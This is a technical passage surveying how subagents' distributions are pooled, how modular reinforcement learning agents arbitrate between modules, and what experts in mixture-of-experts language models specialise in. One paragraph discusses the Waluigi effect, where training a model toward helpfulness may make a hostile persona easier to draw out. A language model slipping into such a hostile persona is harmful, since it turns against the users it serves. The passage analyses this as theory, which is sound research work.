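With three or more outcomes and logarithmic pooling, universal gain is sometimes possible, as the pair with a shared favourite shows. But Lee and colleagues prove that for every group size, there are sets of agents for which no choice of positive weights benefits every member. The pair with opposite favourites is an example. Member 1's probabilities fall steadily from outcome 1 to outcome 3, and so does the ratio of its probabilities to member 2's. Any weight given to member 2 therefore moves probability toward outcomes that member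 1 favours less. Weight given to member 1 affects member 2 in the same way, so both lose under any positive weights.

An agent can benefit from joining a group while one of the smaller agents that make up that agent loses, even if splitting it into these parts leaves the group's overall distribution unchanged. Any distribution whose probabilities are all positive can be written as the logarithmic pool of any number of different distributions. The pool (0.31, 0.38, 0.31) came from one pair of distributions here, but countless other pairs produce the same pool. Being able to split a model's output into subagents is therefore no evidence that the model contains them. Requiring every member to gain rules out some decompositions but does not identify a single true one.

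### How far the pooling theory reaches

Much depends on the choice to treat log-probability as welfare. Lee and colleagues justify it by pointing out that developers train language models to maximise the log-probability of their training text. But training scores a model's probabilities against text that people wrote, whereas Δᵢ scores a member's probabilities against outcomes drawn from the pool. Training pushes a model's probabilities toward the frequencies in the data, while the welfare measure is highest when the outcome the member considers most likely is certain to occur. Even when outcomes follow its own distribution, a member with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has a welfare of −0.898, far below the −0.511 it would have if outcome 1 always happened. The assumption suits an agent whose probabilities express what it is trying to bring about, but not a forecaster, who may give rain a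 probability of 90% and still hope for sunshine.

Whether pooling benefits the members is a separate question from whether the system behaves coherently. The pair with opposite favourites loses at every setting of the weights, but its pool is still a fixed distribution that a system could follow indefinitely. Conversely, a system could satisfy all its members at each step and still pursue different goals at different times. Lee and colleagues analyse one step at a time, with the preceding text held fixed, so their theorems do not address whether a system keeps the same goal through a long task or a change of context.

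Lee and colleagues apply the theory to what users of language models call the Waluigi effect, in which training a model to be helpful may make it easier to draw out a hostile persona. The name comes from the villainous double of a video-game character. In their analysis, if a benevolent component gains weight while the overall distribution stays almost unchanged, and no other benevolent component loses weight, then some opposed component must gain weight too. This follows almost directly from the conditions, because another change must offset the first to keep the distribution nearly the same. They describe the analysis as a theoretical baseline and do not claim to have found such personas in any particular model. They add that the components need not correspond to any identifiable circuit.

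The theory fits some designs exactly. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible token, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. A weighted sum of several models' logits gives a logarithmic pool, as Lee and colleagues note, while averaging their probabilities gives a linear pool. Majority voting among language models follows neither formula, because each model contributes only its answer.

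The experts in a mixture-of-experts model lie outside this scheme, even though their outputs are also summed with weights. The experts have no separate distributions over tokens, so there is nothing to pool and no Δᵢ to calculate. Later layers also transform the sum in ways that do not preserve addition. If one expert contributes +2 to an entry and another contributes −2, and the next step keeps positive numbers but replaces negative ones with zero, the result is 0, although the first expert alone would have produced a 2. Experts in the last layer come closest to fitting the scheme, because in most models only a rescaling and one linear step separate their vectors from the logits. Even there, an expert only adjusts scores that the rest of the network has largely determined.

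## Experiments with agents built from modules that have separate rewards

Adding up modules' values makes sense only if all the values describe the same future behaviour. Designers of modular agents had to deal with this condition in practice soon after they began building them. Most of their experiments use small simulated worlds, such as grids with food and predators, where researchers can work out by hand why an agent fails.

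### Q-decomposition

The basic design comes from *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003). Each module has its own reward and learning process. At every step, each module reports a Q-value for each possible action. An arbiter adds the modules' Q-values for each action and takes the action with the largest sum. Russell and Zimdars tried the design on racing and scheduling problems.

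They argued that this has advantages over having each module recommend a single action. Suppose two modules report these values:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Module 2 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Sum | 10 | **16** | 10 |

If each module reported only its top-valued action, the arbiter would have to choose between left and right. The full reports show that the middle is nearly as good for each module as its top action.

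The design also depends on how the modules learn their values. Two standard learning rules, called Sarsa and Q-learning, move a Q-value a little toward a target after every step. They differ only in the target:

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a), over all actions a

Here r is the module's reward for the step, s′ is the new situation, and a′ is the action the agent actually takes there. The two targets are almost the same for a single agent that usually takes its best action, but they differ in a modular agent because the arbiter often overrules a module.

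Suppose a step earns no reward but leads to the situation in the table, and γ is 0.9. The arbiter will choose the middle there, so Sarsa modules each value the step at 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, for a total of 14.4. Q-learning modules each value it at 0.9 × 10 = 9, for a total of 18. The agent can never collect 18, because it cannot go left and right at once. If another step offered a sure total of 16, an agent with Q-learning modules would reject it and get 14.4.

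Russell and Zimdars found that Sarsa modules achieve a globally optimal policy, while local Q-learning leads to globally suboptimal behaviour. A short proof by Laroche and colleagues shows why it is enough for the modules to evaluate the arbiter's own choices. Let R be the sum of the modules' rewards and Q the sum of their values. If every module uses the action a′ that the arbiter will choose, the targets add up to R + γ · Q(s′, a′). The arbiter chooses the action with the largest summed value, so this total equals R + γ · max Q(s′, a). The resulting equation defines the optimal values for a single agent with the combined reward, and it has only one solution. With Q-learning modules, the last term adds up each module's separate maximum, which makes it too large whenever no single action has the highest value for every module.

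The proof requires every module to use the same discount factor and to receive the full state of the world. With Sarsa, the agent must also phase out random exploratory actions, because Sarsa learns the value of what the agent actually does, including those actions.

Q-learning can be modified so that it provably converges to an optimal policy when rewards are decomposed. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues used such a variant to explain an agent's decisions by comparing actions in terms of different types of reward. For the Pac-Boy player that goes north instead of east, the explanation is that it gives up 0.2 in fruit and gains 3.5 in safety. Such an explanation is misleading if the numbers assume future actions that the agent will not take. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended value decomposition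 to actor-critic methods, which train a policy and an estimate of its value side by side. They wanted to help designers find out why an agent has failed to learn.

### How an attractor arises

Modules that use local Q-learning are egocentric in Laroche and colleagues' sense, and their overestimates can trap the agent in an attractor.

In the two-goal example described earlier, let the first goal be worth r₁ to module 1 and the second r₂ to module 2. The summed values are:

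- Go to the first goal: r₁
- Go to the second goal: r₂
- Wait: γr₁ + γr₂

Each module's value estimates assume that the agent will go to that module's goal next. If both goals are worth 1 and γ = 0.9, each module's estimate for waiting is 0.9. These add up to 1.8, compared with 1 for going to either goal, so the agent waits forever.

Making the goals unequal only partly prevents the agent from getting stuck. If the goals are worth 3 and 1, waiting scores 4γ and going for the better goal scores 3, so the agent still gets stuck when γ is above 0.75. Adding more goals widens the range of γ in which this happens. With ten goals worth 1 each, waiting scores 10γ and going for any one goal scores 1, so the agent gets stuck when γ is above 0.1.

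In general, a situation is an attractor if

max Σ Qⱼ(a) < γ · Σ max Qⱼ(a)

where Qⱼ(a) is module j's value for action a, multiplied by the module's weight if the weights differ. The left side is the largest total that any available action has. The right side is the total that the modules give to losing one turn and then each having its own way. An agent can also be trapped while it keeps moving. If the waiting action carried it at random from one such situation to another, it would wander among them and never take a goal.

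In the second example by Laroche and colleagues, the agent stands with a wall to the south and a fruit two steps away in each of the other three directions. A fruit eaten on the agent's second step from now is worth γ, on the third γ², and on the fourth γ³. Walking into the wall only uses up a step, so each module's fruit would then be eaten on the third step, and the modules' values sum to 3γ². A step north brings the agent closer to one fruit and further from the other two, so the sum is γ + 2γ³. A step east or west gives the same sum as a step north.

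The agent therefore walks into the wall whenever 3γ² > γ + 2γ³. Dividing by γ and rearranging gives (2γ − 1)(1 − γ) > 0, which holds for every γ between 0.5 and 1. At γ = 0.9 the wall scores 2.43 and a step north scores 2.36. Both figures are too high, because an agent that fetched the fruits one after another, going back through the middle each time, would eat them on steps 2, 6 and 10, for a total of 0.90 + 0.59 + 0.39 = 1.88. At γ = 0.4 a step north scores higher than the wall, by 0.53 to 0.48.

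Laroche and colleagues prove that attractors cannot arise if, for every module, no action is worse than losing a turn. Scheduling can meet this condition, because a machine that works on one job delays the others but does not undo them. Navigation does not meet it, because a step toward one fruit is often a step away from another. They also prove that a discount factor of at most 1/(number of actions − 1) rules out attractors in tasks where the agent can reverse every action and no reward is negative. With four directions, the limit is 1/3. Both results guarantee only that the agent keeps making progress toward some goal, not that its policy is the best one.

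### Egocentric, agnostic and empathic planning

Laroche and colleagues compared egocentric planning with two alternatives. An agnostic module treats every later action as equally likely. An empathic module uses the action the arbiter will choose, as Sarsa modules do once the agent has stopped exploring.

With either alternative, the agent in the two-goal example stops waiting and goes to a goal. An agnostic module values the situation at V, the average over three cases: going to its own goal (1), going to the other goal (0) and waiting (0.9V). This gives V = (1 + 0.9V)/3, so V is 0.476. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 0.476 = 0.43 to each module, or 0.86 in total, which is less than the total of 1 for going to a goal at once. With empathic modules, if the arbiter's current rule is to go to the first goal, waiting is worth 0.9 to module 1 and 0 to module 2, so going at once is again better. If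 the rule were to wait for ever, waiting would be worth nothing to either module, and the arbiter would change the rule.

| Planning | Assumed next action | Value of waiting, against 1 for acting | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | The module's own best | 1.80 | Attractors |
| Agnostic | Any, with equal probability | 0.86 | Too much caution near danger |
| Empathic | The arbiter's choice | 0.90 | No guarantee if modules lack part of the state |

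Agnostic planning cannot produce attractors because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, whereas the maximum of a sum need not equal the sum of the maxima. Its weakness is that it assumes the agent will act at random, which the agent does not do. Laroche and colleagues give the example of crossing a bridge. If half the moves at each of three steps lead over the edge, an agnostic module calculates a 7/8 chance of falling, although the agent would choose a safe move every time. The agent may therefore refuse to cross even when there is a large reward on the far side.

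The convergence guarantee for empathic planning is hard to use when each module sees only part of the game's state, which is when designers most want modules. A fruit module that receives only the player's position and whether its own fruit is still there learns quickly because it has few situations to distinguish. But it cannot predict the arbiter's choice, which also depends on the ghosts and the other fruit. It has to estimate that choice, so the proof no longer applies. Laroche and colleagues report that they never saw such modules fail to converge.

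### The Pac-Boy results

In the Pac-Boy experiments, each of the 75 possible fruit positions has its own module. Each position has a 50% chance of holding a fruit at the start of a game, which ends when the player has eaten all the fruit or after 300 steps. Laroche and colleagues compared four modular agents with two non-modular agents, one of them a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate Q-values.

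The egocentric agent with γ = 0.9 behaved as the theory predicts. It went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came too close. It avoided ghosts perfectly but collected little fruit, and it scored barely better than a simple linear learner, the weaker non-modular agent. The DQN was still far from the best possible score and occasionally touched ghosts. Agnostic modules with γ = 0.9 did better but rarely ate all the fruit, because the agent kept too far from the ghosts.

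The agent with empathic modules and γ = 0.9 and the agent with egocentric modules and γ = 0.4 both came close to the best score. The egocentric agent trained slightly faster and tended to finish the game about 20 turns sooner. Its discount factor is above 1/3, the limit for guaranteed safety, and the guarantee doesn't cover this game anyway because the ghosts give penalties. But staying within the limit is sufficient for safety, not necessary. A low discount factor makes the player head for the nearest fruit, which is nearly the best plan in this maze.

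The drawback of this remedy is that a module with γ = 0.4 gives almost no weight to distant rewards. A fruit that the player can reach on its tenth step is worth 0.4⁹ = 0.0003 to such a module, compared with 0.9⁹ = 0.39 when γ = 0.9. Laroche and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to every reward. The empathic agent outperformed the egocentric one even when the empathic agent's noise had 100 times the variance. Empathic planning removes the error that caused the attractor, rather than making the agent short-sighted as a lower discount factor does.

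Designers may still have reason to accept egocentric values because they are easy to learn. Laroche and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 examples from a 5 × 5 grid with five fruits. In one version the network learned the true value of the best route through all the fruit, and in another it learned the sum of the egocentric values. The true values gave much better play when known perfectly, but the egocentric values did better when the network had only 1,000 examples to learn from. It learned even faster with a separate output for each possible fruit position. The value of the best route is complicated because it depends on the order of the fruits, while an egocentric value depends only on the distance to one fruit. The advantage of egocentric values fell sharply as γ approached 1, where attractors returned.

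Agnostic planning has also succeeded in a larger game. Laroche and colleagues cite an earlier agent that split Ms. Pac-Man, one of the hardest Atari games, into hundreds of subtasks and learned them in parallel. Such agents aren't guaranteed to act optimally, so success in one game is weak evidence that the same arbitration will work in another.

### One network or one learner per bodily need

The case for modules is stronger when the agent has to keep meeting several needs at once. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, compared a modular agent with a single network on such a task. The needs resemble those of an animal that has to keep its water, sugar and other internal levels near fixed points.

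The agent moves around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner. It observes the resource levels in the 3 × 3 block of cells around it and its own four internal levels. The internal levels start at 0.5, and their target is 5. Standing on a resource raises the corresponding internal level, while every internal level drops by 0.004 per step. An agent that stays in one corner therefore lets its other three levels fall. Each agent has a single run of 30,000 steps and must learn during that run.

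The single network learned from one reward for all four needs. The modular agent had four smaller networks, one per need, and the arbiter added their Q-values. All the networks received the same observations, and the two agents had the same total number of parameters, about 1.09 million. Dulberg and colleagues chose a discount factor of γ = 0.5 because it gave the best results for the single network, and used it for the modules too.

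They found three differences in favour of the modular agent:

- **Exploration.** Both agents began by acting at random and gradually reduced the share of random actions to 1%. Dulberg and colleagues varied the length of this period from 1 to 10,000 steps. The single network improved as the period grew, while the modular agent did about equally well at every length. With a period of one step, it matched or beat the best single networks.
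- **Speed.** In a comparison of 50 agents of each kind, the modular agents brought their levels to a steady state first. The single networks overshot the targets and took longer to settle.
- **Robustness.** Halfway through the run, the experimenters fixed one internal level at 20, a value neither agent had met before. The single network lost control of the other three levels and showed no clear recovery. The modular agent kept them stable.

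Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the first result occurs because when one module pursues its goal, the agent also explores for the others. When the water module prevails and the agent walks to the water, the food module gains experience of a part of the grid to which it would not have led the agent. Conflict between modules thus varies the agent's behaviour, which a designer would otherwise have to do by adding random actions.

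The robustness result is harder to interpret because the two agents differ in reward as well as structure. Both receive a reward for reducing a quantity called drive. For a module, drive is the square of the distance between its level and the target. For the single network, it is the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of all four distances. The network's reward is therefore not the sum of the modules' rewards. Every distance starts at 4.5. If one level rises by 1 and the others don't change, its module receives 4.5² − 3.5² = 8, while the single network receives 40.5 − 37.15 = 3.35.

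Fixing a level at 20 makes this difference extreme. That level is 15 away from its target and contributes 15⁴ = 50,625 to the sum under the square root. If one of the other levels is off by 1 and the agent corrects it, the single network's reward is √50,626 − √50,625, or about 0.002. The reward would have been 1 if all the other levels had been on target. The module responsible for the corrected level receives a reward of 1 in both cases. The disturbance therefore removed nearly all of the single network's incentive to correct its other levels, and a different formula might have avoided much of the damage. Separate rewards protect a module from this interference, but the experiment does not show how well a single network would perform if its reward were a plain sum.

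The low discount factor also matters, because the modules were egocentric and γ = 0.5 is the threshold at which the three-fruit agent starts to walk into the wall. A task that required planning many steps ahead might have exposed the same fault here.

A later journal version, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extended the comparison to a variety of environments. Modular agents again explored without prompting and coped better with changing environments. They also maintained their levels better as the number of conflicting needs grew. The supporting analysis attributed the last two advantages to the modules' exploration and their more efficient representation of the task. These experiments measure how well an agent meets its needs, so they give only indirect evidence about whether its goals are coherent. The change halfway through the run comes closest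 to a direct test, since an agent with stable goals should keep pursuing the remaining three needs.

### When reward scales differ

Dulberg and colleagues' four modules all used the same reward formula, so their values were comparable from the start. In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Simpkins and Isbell studied modules whose values are not comparable, as can happen when a programmer takes a module from someone else's agent. Their test world is a 5 × 5 grid in which a bunny must find food and avoid a wolf. The positions of the bunny, food and wolf give 25³ = 15,625 possible situations, but each of the two modules tracks only two of these positions and so needs to distinguish only 25² = 625.

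The food module receives 1 for eating and −0.1 for every other step. The wolf module receives −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for every step on which the bunny avoids it. These rewards would not allow a fair comparison between designs, so Simpkins and Isbell used a separate score: 1 for a step with food, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. They then multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, to imitate a module written by a programmer who used larger numbers. An agent with Sarsa modules and a summing arbiter settled at a lower score than it had with the original rewards.

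This failure is different from an attractor. Multiplying the rewards is equivalent to setting a penalty of 10 for meeting the wolf and a reward of 1 for a safe step. The modified agent pursues that combined goal about as consistently as the original pursued its own, but that goal is no longer the one the designer intended. A bunny that hides from the wolf and seldom eats may still have coherent preferences.

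Their alternative, called Arbi-Q, uses an arbiter that learns from experience which module to follow in which situation. At each step the arbiter picks one module, and the agent takes the action that module rates highest. The arbiter has its own reward, in this case the score, and comes to follow the wolf module when the wolf is near and the food module otherwise. Multiplying a module's values by ten does not change which action it rates highest, so the agent's performance did not suffer. Arbi-Q scored about as well as the summing agent with matched scales, and it worked equally well with Sarsa and Q-learning modules.

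Arbi-Q meets the demand for scale-free modules by giving the arbiter the final decision, a power that no voter may have under Arrow's conditions. Somebody must write the arbiter's reward, which determines the trade-off between food and safety. The arbiter may also need to observe the full state of the world. In the bunny's case, its table would have 15,625 × 2 entries, one for each combination of situation and module, which is half as many as an ordinary agent with four actions would need. Arbi-Q would also miss the middle option in the first table of values, because the action always comes from a single module's list of favourites.

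Simpkins (2017), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, had already built such an arbiter into a programming language in which an agent consists of behaviour modules and one reward for the whole agent. The experiments in both works use small grids, and Simpkins and Isbell leave tests on larger problems to future work.

### Auctions for the right to act

An auction replaces the learned arbiter with prices. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, studied a design in which every action has its own bidder. At each step the highest bidder's action goes through, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. In return, it receives any reward from the environment plus the discounted value of the highest bid at the next step, as if it had bought the current situation and sold the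 next one:

profit = reward + γ · (highest bid at the next step) − (highest rival bid now)

Under this rule, losing bidders receive nothing, and a bidder does best by bidding exactly what winning is worth to it. Suppose winning is worth 0.9 to a bidder and the highest rival bid is 0.7. Any bid above 0.7 wins and earns 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, so raising the bid further changes nothing. If the rival had bid 1.0, winning would lose the bidder 0.1.

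The honest bids are also the Q-values of the actions. If an action at the final step earns 1, its bidder bids 1. The action that leads to that step earns no immediate reward, but its bidder sells the next situation for 1, so with γ = 0.9 it bids 0.9. In this version each bidder also enters a copy of itself that makes the same bid, so the winner pays its full bid, and the previous winner receives that amount multiplied by γ.

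*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the earlier paper that introduced the scheme, showed that the optimal policy for the whole agent is a Nash equilibrium among the bidders, meaning that no bidder can gain by changing only its own strategy. Each bidder meets two of the criteria for a sub-policy, because it proposes an action and maximises its own profit, yet the whole can act like a single optimal agent. However, proving that an equilibrium exists does not prove that learning will always reach it.

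Chang and colleagues were mainly interested in how agents adapt when a task changes. They trained agents on a three-step task whose best sequence of actions was A, B, C, then changed the task so that only the last action had to be different. The auction adapted 13.9 times as efficiently as PPO, a widely used method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, although the two had learned the first task at similar speeds. They attribute the gain to the bidders having independent learning signals, which lets the bidder for C lower its bids without changing the functions that chose A and B. The figure comes from one very small task, and their proof covers only sequences of decisions without cycles.

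### Votes between moral theories

An auction works when all the bidders use one currency, but moral theories may have no common unit of value. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by Ecoffet and Lehman, concerns agents that do not know which moral theory is right. It draws on Q-decomposition and research on voting. One can treat each theory as a module weighted by its credence, the probability that the theory is correct.

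Take an agent that controls a runaway trolley. One theory counts deaths. The other strongly condemns killing and mildly condemns putting a passenger at risk. The agent can divert the trolley and kill one person, do nothing and let five die, or brake hard, which lets two die and endangers a passenger:

| | Divert | Do nothing | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1, credence 0.6 | −1 | −5 | −2 |
| Theory 2, credence 0.4 | −100 | 0 | −10 |
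| Votes for the favourite | **0.6** | 0.4 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | −40.6 | **−3.0** | −5.2 |
| Weighted sum, each theory rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | **0.81** |

The plain sum selects the second theory's top option because that theory's numbers are larger, even though it is the less likely of the two. A vote removes that advantage but ignores how badly each theory's top option scores under the other. Rescaling takes some account of this and selects the compromise.

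An agent that rescales the theories' values afresh in every situation may abandon a plan halfway through without having learned anything new. Rescaling this way gives a trivial choice the same range of values as a choice between life and death, so the trade-off between the theories changes from one step to the next. A single rescaling for the whole task avoids this, but the designer needs to know in advance what range of values each theory will produce.

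### Following one member for a whole episode

Some arbiters let one component control the agent for a long time before passing control to another. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016), Osband, Blundell and colleagues trained a network with several output branches, called heads, which share the lower layers but estimate Q-values separately. The heads have the same goal but differ because they start from different random weights and learn from different portions of the agent's experience. According to *Cross Learning in Deep Q-Networks* (2020), the agent picks one head at random at the start of each training episode and takes the action with that head's highest Q-value at each step until the episode ends.

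How well the agent explored depended on how long one head stayed in control. Osband and colleagues tested the same kind of network with other arbiters, including a majority vote of the heads at every step and a new random head at every step. In their test domain, only the agent that kept one head for the whole episode managed *deep exploration*, and it did so even with few heads. Deep exploration means following a long sequence of steps to find out what lies at the end.

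For example, suppose a reward lies ten steps to the right, and half the heads favour going right at every step while the other half favour left. An agent that follows one randomly chosen head per episode reaches the reward in half of its episodes. An agent that picks a new head at random at each step has a 1 in 2¹⁰ (1 in 1,024) chance of walking straight there. If slightly fewer than half of the heads favour right, an agent that follows the majority vote never goes right.

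The successful agent scores poorly on agreement between repeated runs, because it may do different things in different episodes, but it follows one plan throughout each episode. The agent that picks a new head at every step is inconsistent within an episode, where inconsistency does the most harm. The majority vote is consistent both within and across episodes, but it still fails because it always overrides the minority choice that would have led to the reward.

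### Modular agents in 2025 and 2026

The results on arbitration in this line of work are mostly old, and they come from grids, mazes and short chains of decisions. More recent agents use modules in richer settings, but the modules often share one reward.

*Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (Shtossel and Kaminka, 2026) reports simulations of robots that search for items and carry them to a base. Each robot has to learn how to avoid collisions, but some popular robots have only a few kilobytes of memory. A single learner that records whether each of 24 surrounding cells is occupied has 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible situations to store. With 24 separate learners, one for each cell, the robot needs to store only 48 situations, two per learner.

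Each simulated robot had eight range sensors, with a separate learner for each sensor. Every learner recommended a direction for the whole robot, and a fixed procedure called the council combined the eight recommendations into one movement. Shtossel and Kaminka found that this design performed about as well as learning from the full state. All eight learners received the same reward, so the result supports dividing up what an agent observes but is not evidence about modules with conflicting goals.

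*Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an agent with four controllers: stabilise, avoid, approach and explore. Each proposes a movement and a priority. An arbiter turns the priorities into weights with a softmax and adds up the weighted movements, much as a mixture-of-experts layer combines its experts' outputs. If the avoid controller has priority 2 and the other three have 0, it receives 71% of the weight. The controllers are trained on one total loss for the whole agent, although their names suggest separate drives. Blending can also make movements cancel out. If one controller proposes a sharp left turn around an obstacle and another an equally sharp right turn, equal weights send the agent straight ahead. Russell and Zimdars avoided this problem by having modules report values instead of movements.

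*Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (2025) uses separate rewards in a benchmark based on an industrial plant that sorts and presses material. One agent controls the sorting and is rewarded for keeping the material in each container pure. Another controls the pressing and is rewarded for a combination of throughput and efficiency. The benchmark compares the pair with a single agent that has one unified reward. No arbiter chooses between the two specialists, because each operates its own machinery, but they affect each other through the material that passes between them. The sorting reward always lies between −1 and 1, which keeps it from growing without limit but does not determine how much purity is worth a given amount of throughput.

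Other work uses several learners to protect old skills. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) addresses continual learning, in which tasks change over time and a network that adapts to a new task may lose what it learned on the last one. An ensemble can keep several policies and activate or weight them as conditions change. The components attempt the same task in different ways, as the heads of bootstrapped DQN do. When the arbiter's weights change in such an agent, they may therefore reflect a new estimate of which policy works best while the goal stays the same.

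## What experts in language models are found to do

The designer of a modular agent decides what each module is for by giving it a reward, but nobody assigns work to the experts in a mixture-of-experts language model. Training adjusts the router and the experts together, so researchers have to examine the finished model to find out what each expert does.

Research before 2026 gave two main answers to what experts do, which Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) describe as opposing camps in *The Expert Strikes Back*. The developers of DeepSeek-V3 and of OLMoE, a small open model, reported experts that specialise in broad subjects such as biology or programming. Jiang and colleagues, who built Mixtral, and the developers of OpenMoE, another open model, found that routing mostly followed surface patterns, such as the token's identity or the surrounding grammar.

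Both camps relied largely on counting how often the router selected each expert on texts sorted by subject. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, point out several weaknesses of this method. The count can reveal only divisions that match the labels researchers chose in advance. Each label covers a whole text, although a mathematics problem about a shopping trip contains many words unrelated to mathematics. The count also treats all selected experts alike, even one that contributes almost nothing to the layer's output. The 2026 studies measure other things, which is one reason their results differ.

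### The standing committee

The main evidence against subject experts comes from Wang and colleagues, who found that models mostly used the same experts for different subjects. They tested OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and sorted the subjects into nine groups, including mathematics, chemistry, humanities, and business and law. OLMoE runs 8 of its 64 experts per layer on each token, DeepSeek-V2-Lite runs 6 of 64, and Qwen3 runs 8 of 128. DeepSeek-V2-Lite also has two shared experts that process every token, which are meant to handle the common work so that the others can specialise.

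Wang and colleagues call the recurring group a "standing committee" and identify it separately in each layer:

1. They record the router's weights for all the experts at the last token of each question, and average them over the questions in each subject group.
2. They keep the groups whose questions produce weights similar to one another and different from those of other groups.
3. They rank the experts within each group by average weight. Any expert outside the top k gets rank k + 1.
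4. They keep the experts that reach the top k in more than 80% of the groups. With nine groups, this means at least eight.
5. They calculate each remaining expert's average rank and how much its rank varies between groups. An expert joins the committee unless another candidate does at least as well on both measures and better on one.

Suppose three candidates have average ranks of 2, 3 and 4, with variances of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5. The first has the best average rank, and the second has the lowest variance. The third is worse than the second on both measures, so the committee consists of the first two.

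The committees had between one and five experts. In one deep layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5% of the routing weight. OLMoE's committees were weaker, and in one of its layers the committee's only expert received 14.5%.

To compare two subjects, Wang and colleagues took the top k experts for each and divided the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of eight that share seven experts score 7/9, or 0.78. The average score was about 0.87 in all three models. The lowest was 0.53, in Qwen3, equivalent to sharing between five and six of eight experts. Two lists of eight drawn at random from 128 experts would share half an expert on average, for a score of about 0.03.

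Which experts belong to the committee depends on how many experts the model runs per token. When Wang and colleagues made OLMoE run six experts per token instead of eight, only 39% of the original committee members remained. The figure was 17% with four experts and below 30% with 12 or 16.

### The effect of measuring at the last token

Multiple-choice prompts about chemistry and law may end in much the same way, for example with a list of options and a request for an answer. In both cases the model then has to produce a letter. The same experts may run at that point because the immediate task is the same, even if earlier tokens in the two questions went to different experts.

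The usual training penalty on unequal use of the experts applies to averages over many tokens. Given this penalty, it would be surprising if four of 64 experts held 70% of the weight across all text, but less surprising if they did so only at one position in one kind of prompt.

The format of a task also affects which parts of a model are most important. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, identified the most important neurons, the small units inside each expert, for different kinds of text. When two samples had the same content and format, their sets of important neurons overlapped by 67% for multiple-choice text and 61% for text of the kind a model generates. When the same content appeared in different formats, the overlap was 35%.

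Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis on 1,000 passages of ordinary web text in ten languages, using only DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They again found small committees, with one to four members that held between 12% and 66% of the routing weight. Committees are therefore unlikely to arise only from multiple-choice questions. But the passages were grouped by language, not subject, so the test does not show whether texts on law and chemistry use the same experts. Wang and colleagues also say they used the same procedure, and they mention no change from recording at the last token.

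The members were mostly different. Wang and colleagues list the web-text committees for 14 layers, with 28 places in all. Only eight of these places belong to an expert that is also on the MMLU committee for the same layer, and in six layers the two committees share no members. Randomly chosen committees of the same sizes would share about one member across all 14 layers, so some experts seem to be heavily used for both kinds of text. But most of the committee changes with the text, so "standing" is too strong a word. The comparison cannot separate the effect of format from that of language, because the MMLU questions are in English.

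Wang and colleagues suggest that the committee handles reasoning and syntax while other experts supply subject knowledge. In their examples, question marks and words such as "Which", "Suppose" and "the" activated the same committee members in several subjects, while chemical symbols and financial terms activated a wider range of experts. This pattern fits their suggestion about syntax, but an expert that responds to "Suppose" need not control the reasoning that follows.

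### Experts as specialists in small tasks

Herbst and colleagues argue that both older views were partly right, and that an expert usually performs a narrow operation, often within a particular kind of text. They measured an expert's effect on a passage as the size of its output multiplied by its routing weight. They then gave a language model the 20 passages with the strongest effect, together with the tokens whose scores the expert raised most, and prompted it to describe the expert's role in a sentence. They applied this method to layers of OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5, another open model.

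| Model and layer | Speciality | What the expert does |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 1 | Endings of chemical and biological words | Helps complete rare terms after pieces such as "amine" |
| OLMoE, layer 4 | Patents and legal documents | Raises the scores of words such as "inventor" |
| OLMoE, layer 14 | Rules of role-playing games | Links "DR" with "Damage Reduction" |
| OLMoE, layer 15 | LaTeX, a notation for typesetting | Raises the scores of closing brackets |
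| ERNIE-4.5, layer 15 | Words such as "and" and "or" | Raises "like" after "boots and the" |
| Qwen3, layer 44 | Administrative geography of Iran | Raises the names of places |

A second language model could use the descriptions to identify which new passages had activated an expert. For most experts, the F1 score was above 0.8, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. But the descriptions are based on the passages where each expert had its largest effects, so they may leave out much of what it does on other tokens.

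Herbst and colleagues also tested 30 OLMoE experts with 20 sentences each, written from the descriptions. In one, "We need to address the elephant in the room", they expected the expert to run on "the" and raise the score of "room". In most cases the expert was among the eight largest contributors to the expected word. The router did not select the expert in 80% of control sentences, which were written for other experts.

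OLMoE runs only eight of the 64 experts in a layer, so ranking among the top eight means little more than that the router selected the expert. An expert chosen at random would go unselected 87.5% of the time, so the 80% figure is no better than chance. The router usually selected the expert on sentences written for it, which is more informative because it would happen only 12.5% of the time by chance. This is evidence that the descriptions capture when an expert runs, but weaker evidence that they capture what it contributes.

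To measure how narrowly experts specialise, Herbst and colleagues grouped the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and compared the tokens each expert promoted with the average for its layer. In late layers of OLMoE, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Some increase was to be expected, because splitting a cluster into smaller ones cannot reduce this kind of difference. For instance, an expert that promotes only closing brackets may look average if all punctuation is in one cluster, but highly specialised if closing brackets have their own. The size of the increase still suggests that the experts differ mainly at this finer level.

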